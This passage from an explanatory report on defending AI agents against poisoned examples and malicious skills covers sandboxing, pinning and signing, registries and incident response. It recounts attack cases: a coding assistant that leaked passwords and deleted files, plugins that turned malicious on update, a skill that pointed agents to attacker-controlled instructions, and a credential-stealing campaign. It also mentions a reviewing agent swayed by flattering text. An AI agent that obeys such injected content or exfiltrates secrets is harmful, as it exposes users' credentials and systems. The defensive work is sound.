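All of these methods are meant to keep the answer right. Users of agents also need limits that hold when the answer is wrong, and these must be enforced outside the model. For example, if the operating system blocks access to a file, the agent can't open it even if a bad example leads the model to try.

Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its task requires. An agent that labels code only needs to read one repository. If it can't write files, install packages or use the network, a poisoned example can make it mislabel a function but not delete one. An agent that repairs code needs more access, but it can work on a copy, without permission to publish changes or read passwords. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's cybersecurity agency, advised organisations to limit agents to the minimum permissions for approved tasks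 and to keep human approval for high-impact actions.

Sandboxing limits what an agent can reach by running it in a closed environment. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains why a sandbox has to restrict both files and network connections. A misled agent could send out any secret it can read if the network is open, and it could use open access to files to alter the system, escape the sandbox and then reach the network.

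In the Context7 attack, a coding assistant leaked passwords and deleted files. If the passwords had been outside the sandbox, the assistant would have had nothing to copy, and if it could have written only to a working copy, the deletion would have done little damage. The network limit is less certain to help, because coding agents often need to reach code-hosting sites, and a rule that allows a whole site also allows an attacker's repository on it. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports that Anthropic revised its own designs partly because of failures along permitted network paths.

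Keeping secrets out of a sandbox is therefore safer than trying to stop them from leaving it. Willison (2026), a software developer, quotes Anthropic's point that nobody can steal credentials that never entered the sandbox, whether the cause is a user, an attacker or the model itself.

Scripts that come with a skill should run inside the same sandbox. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (Qu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed defences for agents and found that most general ones assume the tools themselves are trustworthy. A policy that controls which tools an agent may call does not protect against hidden code in a permitted tool.

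### Approving new dependencies

A person can also approve actions one at a time, but people stop paying attention. Anthropic's *The ways we contain Claude across products* (2026) reports that users approved about 93 percent of the permission prompts in Claude Code and looked less closely at each one as the number grew. Approval is best saved for rare events that are hard to undo.

Adding a new software package is a good candidate for human approval. It happens much less often than editing a file, and the package's code may run on every machine that installs the project. The simplest control is a list of approved packages that the installer enforces. If an example leads the agent to request anything else, the installation fails, and a person decides whether to extend the list. The law firm Reed Smith gives similar advice for third-party components in its summary of several governments' guidance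 on agents.

The approval rule should cover changes to dependency lists, package sources, build settings and any file that agents read for instructions, as well as installations. In Shmueli's Context Hub experiment, Opus kept the missing package out of its code but sometimes listed it in the project's guideline file. The software can make the files covered by the rule read-only for the agent and show a person each proposed change.

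These limits don't protect the agent's judgement. Qu, Xu and colleagues describe an agent that reviews papers and becomes too favourable because of flattering text in a submission, without making any forbidden tool calls. Similarly, an agent that copies a false example can write a function with a missing safety check while editing only the files it is allowed to edit. The function then leaves the sandbox as finished work and runs with whatever access the product has. Tests can catch the mistake, but someone should write them without using the supplied examples, because an agent that repeats the mistake in both the code and the tests will produce tests that the faulty code passes.

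## Checking origin, controlling updates and responding to a bad supply

An acceptance test covers only the examples a team tested, so the team also needs to know whether it is still loading the same ones. Software developers have the same problem with the code libraries they download, and most of their safeguards also work for demonstrations.

### Pinning a reviewed set

Suppose a team has reviewed 200 labelled code snippets from a supplier. It saves them in one file and runs the file through SHA-256, a standard cryptographic hash function that turns any file into a 64-character string. The same file always produces the same string, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file that matches it. The team keeps the string in its own code repository, and its software recomputes the hash each time before it loads the examples.

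An intruder at the supplier changes the label on row 87 from "defective" to "sound". The other 199 rows stay the same, but the file now has a completely different hash. The team's software compares this hash with that of the reviewed file and refuses to load the new file because the two differ. The software can keep using a saved copy of the reviewed set while someone compares the two files to find the changed row.

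Fixing a dependency to one reviewed version in this way is called pinning. It also catches a change in the order of the examples, which can affect accuracy. The team has to keep the approved hash where the intruder can't change it. If the team's software fetches both the file and the hash from the supplier, the intruder can replace both.

A matching hash shows only that the file hasn't changed. If a row already had the wrong label when the team reviewed the file, the hash will still match and the wrong label will load every day.

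The team should pin the content rather than a version number, which a supplier can reuse. Soldani (2026), in *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, advises users to pin plugins to an archive's hash or to a Git commit. A commit is a saved state of a project that Git, a version-control system, identifies by a hash. Trent (2026), in *How to Keep the AI Agent Skills Inventory Honest*, also accepts a Git tag, which is a name for a commit. Soldani's rule is safer because the repository's owner can move a tag to another commit.

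The pin also has to cover whatever the package loads later. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a demonstration by the security company SafeDep in which a skill's script names an outside software package without fixing its version. A reviewer finds nothing wrong because no harmful version exists yet. The attacker publishes one afterwards, and the script installs it on its next run. A lockfile, which records the exact version of every package, prevents this with little work.

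### What the other safeguards prove

| Safeguard | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Pinned hash | The file is the one the team reviewed | Whether the reviewers missed an error |
| Signature | The holder of a particular key approved this exact file | Whether the holder is honest and still controls the key |
| Provenance record | Who made the examples and how they reached the user | Whether the answers are right |
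| Inventory | Which applications use which version | Anything nobody entered |
| Reviewed updates | A person read each change before it took effect | Errors the reviewer couldn't recognise |
| Separate write and approval rights | One ordinary account can't both make and approve a change | Collusion, or an administrator who can bypass the rule |

A supplier signs a file with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Unlike a pinned hash, a signature works for a version the user has never seen, so it suits frequent updates. But the user accepts whatever the supplier signs, including a set of examples that is worse than the last one. Li, Wu and colleagues expect signing by verified publishers to stop attackers who register look-alike names. Signing would only make it harder to take over a genuine publisher's repository, since an intruder who also steals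 the key can sign bad examples.

A provenance record for demonstrations is most useful if it covers each row. It can name the person who wrote the input, the person or model that produced the answer, and the reviewer who approved it. In a store built from saved chats, the record would show that a stranger wrote the question and a model wrote the answer. The supplier should also sign the record, because otherwise anyone who can edit the examples may be able to edit the record too.

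Soldani recommends recording each plugin's owner, purpose, version, exact identity, approval date and removal procedure. An inventory of prompts and example sets can use the same fields, plus acceptance-test results and the applications that use each set. Trent suggests keeping skills in a Git repository where named owners review every change against a short security checklist. Prompts belong in the repository too, because after the LangSmith flaw OSV advised organisations to review them like application code.

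The person who edits the examples should not be able to approve them, and the approved hash needs the same protection as the file. Otherwise an attacker with one stolen account can change a label and update the hash to match. If a store leaves review to the customer, as Google's does, the customer can have contributors propose changes in a repository, require a second person to approve them, and give upload permission only to an automated account.

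### Approval that outlasts the reviewed version

Someone who installs a skill approves its current contents. Li, Wu and colleagues point out that the approval attaches to the skill's name and carries over to every later session. If the author or an intruder changes the files, the approval also covers the new version, and the Agent Skills standard has no way to notify the user.

*A Blind Trust, the Bloody Thrust* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested plugins that were harmless at installation and turned malicious in an update. The attack worked on all seven agent programs tested and in 77 percent of 1,000 runs. Those runs assumed that the user had installed the plugin and received the update, so the figure does not measure a user's chance of being attacked.

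According to Anthropic's plugin documentation, Claude Code automatically updates plugins from Anthropic's official marketplaces by default, but not those from third-party marketplaces. Soldani, who checked the documentation in November 2026, lists some exceptions, including automatic updates for marketplaces added from claude.ai. When an update arrives, Claude Code prompts the user to reload. Li, Zhang and colleagues found that it did not ask the user to approve the individual commands an update had added.

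An attacker may not need to update the skill. In June 2026 the security firm AIR built a harmless-looking skill that told agents to read documentation at a web address AIR controlled. The maintainers of an open-source collection reviewed the skill and merged it, and AIR advertised it on Instagram. AIR later replaced the documentation with malicious instructions. Constantin (2026) reports in *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* that the skill had passed scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA.

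AIR says the skill reached 26,000 agents. In *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, Hoppe (2026) traces the pull request and the review on GitHub, and cautions that the original report comes from a company that sells security products. The method doesn't depend on how many agents the skill reached. A hash of the skill's own files would have matched throughout, because the text that changed was outside those files.

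Many other skills could change in the same way. Li, Wu and colleagues cite a scan by AIR's researchers, who found that 17,822 of 142,836 published skills, about one in eight, relied on outside instructions that somebody could change. A team that wants to use such a skill can copy the linked pages into the package, review them, pin the whole package and block the link.

Li, Wu and colleagues propose tying each approval to a hash of the content, so that any change requires a new approval. Because users would find this tiresome, they suggest asking again only when a change is large enough. A size threshold suits demonstrations poorly, because changing one label from "defective" to "sound" is a very small edit and would probably not trigger a new approval.

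### When a service picks examples for each query

A file of 200 examples can be checked against a single hash. A hosted service that stores 1,000 examples and returns any three of them in any order can produce about 997 million different blocks of text, so nobody can review them all in advance. Pinning the whole store only partly solves this problem, because a malicious operator can still choose which three examples to send.

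The user can first ask for a versioned store of examples. Each request specifies a snapshot, and the service picks only from that snapshot until the user approves a newer one. Posit, a software company, sells something similar for agent plugins. *How to secure your organization's agent plugins in Posit Package Manager* (Allen, 2026) describes a marketplace pinned to a snapshot that the customer controls. This is a vendor's account of its own product, and it concerns packages that users install, not examples chosen for each query.

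If the supplier lets the user export the store once, the user can enforce part of this without further help from the supplier. The user reviews the exported examples, saves a hash of each one, and has the application discard any delivered example whose hash isn't on the list. For 1,000 examples, the list is 32 kilobytes. This check blocks altered and added examples but not a misleading selection of approved ones.

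To check the selection of examples, the user also needs the supplier to keep the encoder, the ranking rule and the number of examples fixed within each version. The user can then repeat the selection for a sample of queries and compare the results. A supplier may refuse because its ranking method is a trade secret, and the user then has to treat the selection as unchecked. A user with an exported copy can avoid this problem by running the retrieval in-house.

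Signed responses help after something has gone wrong. The signature should cover the query, the snapshot, the examples in their delivered order and the time, so the user can show what the supplier sent and detect whether a proxy altered the examples on the way.

The user should keep an independent log of each delivered prompt, because an intruder who controls the supplier may be able to edit the supplier's log.

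### What registries and protocols enforce in late 2026

Several kinds of catalogue check who is publishing. Far fewer check what they publish, and the large open skill marketplaces require neither check.

| Catalogue | Publisher identity | Review before listing | Control of versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's official plugin marketplace | Name reserved for Anthropic | Anthropic chooses the plugins | Automatic updates on by default |
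| Anthropic's community marketplace | Catalogue name reserved for Anthropic | Automated validation and safety screening | Nearly every plugin pinned to a commit |
| MCP Registry | Proof of control over a GitHub name or web domain | No guaranteed review | Published details mostly fixed |
| Large open skill marketplaces | No verified identity | No mandatory security review | Approval tied to the skill's name |

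Anthropic stops other marketplaces from using the names of its official ones and checks this every time Claude Code loads a marketplace. Where the community catalogue pins a plugin to a commit, Claude Code won't install any other commit, according to Soldani. But Anthropic warns that it doesn't control what plugins contain and can't verify that they work as intended. A user who relies on the screening alone therefore has no assurance about the examples in a plugin.

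The MCP Registry is the Model Context Protocol project's official catalogue of servers. Publishers must prove that they control the name they publish under, either through GitHub or through a domain's records or website. Only an organisation's owners can publish under its GitHub name, according to the project's publishing guide. These checks make it hard to impersonate a company, but they provide little evidence that the company's examples are safe. The registry leaves security scanning to other catalogues and package registries, according to its documentation.

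Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry Moderation Policy* tells users to assume "minimal-to-no moderation". The maintainers remove malware, spam, illegal content and servers that don't work, but not low-quality servers or servers with security vulnerabilities. A server that gives out wrong code samples by mistake could therefore stay listed. When the registry opened in September 2025, the Model Context Protocol (2025) project expected companies with strict security needs to build private registries on top of it.

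Model Context Protocol's *Prompts* (2026) sets some rules for servers that supply prompts, which can include demonstrations. It marks requirements with "MUST" and advice with "SHOULD". A server must return its current list of prompts when asked, but it may change the list at any time. It should notify subscribed clients when the list changes, but this is not required. Because the advice covers changes to the list, a server could presumably rewrite a prompt under the same name without sending a notice.

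The list may also vary with the client's credentials. This has good uses, such as hiding prompts a user has no right to see, but it also means a test account and a working account can legitimately receive different lists.

Both sides must validate prompts to prevent injection attacks and unauthorised access. The rule doesn't specify a method, and a check for injected commands would miss a mislabelled snippet because it contains none. A prompt's definition has fields for its name, title, description, icons and arguments, but none for a hash or signature.

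The July 2026 version of the protocol did not change that. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), servers must now state how long a list of prompts stays fresh, and they should identify themselves in every result. A user who wants signed examples over MCP therefore has to arrange the signing with the supplier.

Li, Zhang and colleagues place supply-chain compromise within two broader sets of guidance, the attack taxonomy of the US standards agency NIST and the guidance for agentic applications from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security advice. A company can adopt this guidance as its own policy or write it into a contract with a supplier, but it does not oblige a registry to review or sign anything.

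### Why removal leaves copies in use

Removing a skill from a marketplace stops new installations from there, but it doesn't affect users who already have the skill, because installing it copied a folder of files to their machines. Li, Wu and colleagues note that the standard has no channel for disabling those copies.

In a credential-stealing campaign on skills.sh, a public skill registry run by the cloud company Vercel, attackers cloned real skills under similar names and added malicious code once people had installed the clones. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* reports that the skills were trending on 11 July 2026 and still trending when Zenity's researchers noticed them on 1 August. Defenders had spotted another upload by the same attackers, `paperclip-ai`, within an hour.

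Once notified, the hosting platforms removed the skills within twelve hours. By then copies had reached other repositories, sites that mirror the registry, and users' own machines. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports that users still had to delete their copies by hand. The registry's counter had passed 1.7 million installations for the whole family of skills. The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* reports Zenity's warning that this total does not represent unique victims.

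Removal can also be slow. When Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues published their survey of skill marketplaces for Snyk in February 2026 (*Technical Report*), at least eight skills they had confirmed as malicious were still available on ClawHub.

The MCP Registry marks a removed server as "deleted" but normally keeps its details available. The Model Context Protocol project recommends that other catalogues track this status and suggests that they may want to drop deleted servers, but it requires neither. A user who installed from one of those catalogues may never see the status, so the team's own inventory is a more reliable way to find affected machines.

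### Responding to a bad supply

Suppose a second team uses the same 200 snippets as the first but has not pinned them. Its software puts row 87, with the false label, into the prompts for 600 of its 50,000 queries before anyone notices. The team can respond as follows:

1. Stop the supply. Block the plugin or service, turn off automatic updates, and switch to the last approved examples or to none. Restart any agent sessions, because a running session may still have the old material loaded.
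2. Keep the evidence. Save the prompts, answers, logs and a copy of the bad package before deleting anything.
3. Find the affected outputs. Search the saved prompts for the bad example. The search should go back to the last delivery that matches an approved version, since the supply may have gone bad long before anyone noticed. If the team didn't save its prompts, it has to treat every answer since then as suspect.
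4. Rerun those queries without the supplied examples. If the model does the task badly without any, use a trusted set instead. If 60 of the 600 answers change, a person checks those first, along with any others that led to a costly decision. An unchanged answer can still be wrong.
5. Clean what the agent saved. Check its memory, project instructions, dependency lists and settings, and restore clean versions from before the first bad delivery.
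6. Revoke credentials. Replace every password, key and access token that the plugin or agent could read.
7. Notify the people affected. They include users who received wrong answers, other teams with the same supply, the supplier and the registry. The team should also check whether a law or contract requires it to tell anyone else.

If the supply could run code or reach the network, the team should revoke credentials right after stopping it, before rerunning queries, because a thief can use a stolen key in the meantime. The skills.sh campaign collected SSH keys (used to log in to servers), cloud credentials and the tokens developers use to publish packages, so anyone who installed those skills has to replace credentials for several services.

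Deleting a package may leave parts of it behind. Soldani notes that Claude Code keeps an uninstalled plugin's cached files for 14 days, and for longer if the user has no other plugins. A plugin can also be installed separately for one user and for a whole project, so the team has to check both. As a final check, he recommends trying to run something the plugin provided to confirm that it is gone.

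Memory and instruction files need separate attention because agents keep reading them after a skill is removed. Li, Wu and colleagues recommend monitoring these files with hashes, which teams can do without any change to the standard. A team that has hashes from before the incident can quickly see which files changed, but it still has to read the changes because some will be the users' own.

The notice should include the hash of the bad package as well as its name. In the skills.sh campaign, attackers placed copies of one installation file in seven locations. A search for a single name or address could have missed some copies, but all seven had the same hash.
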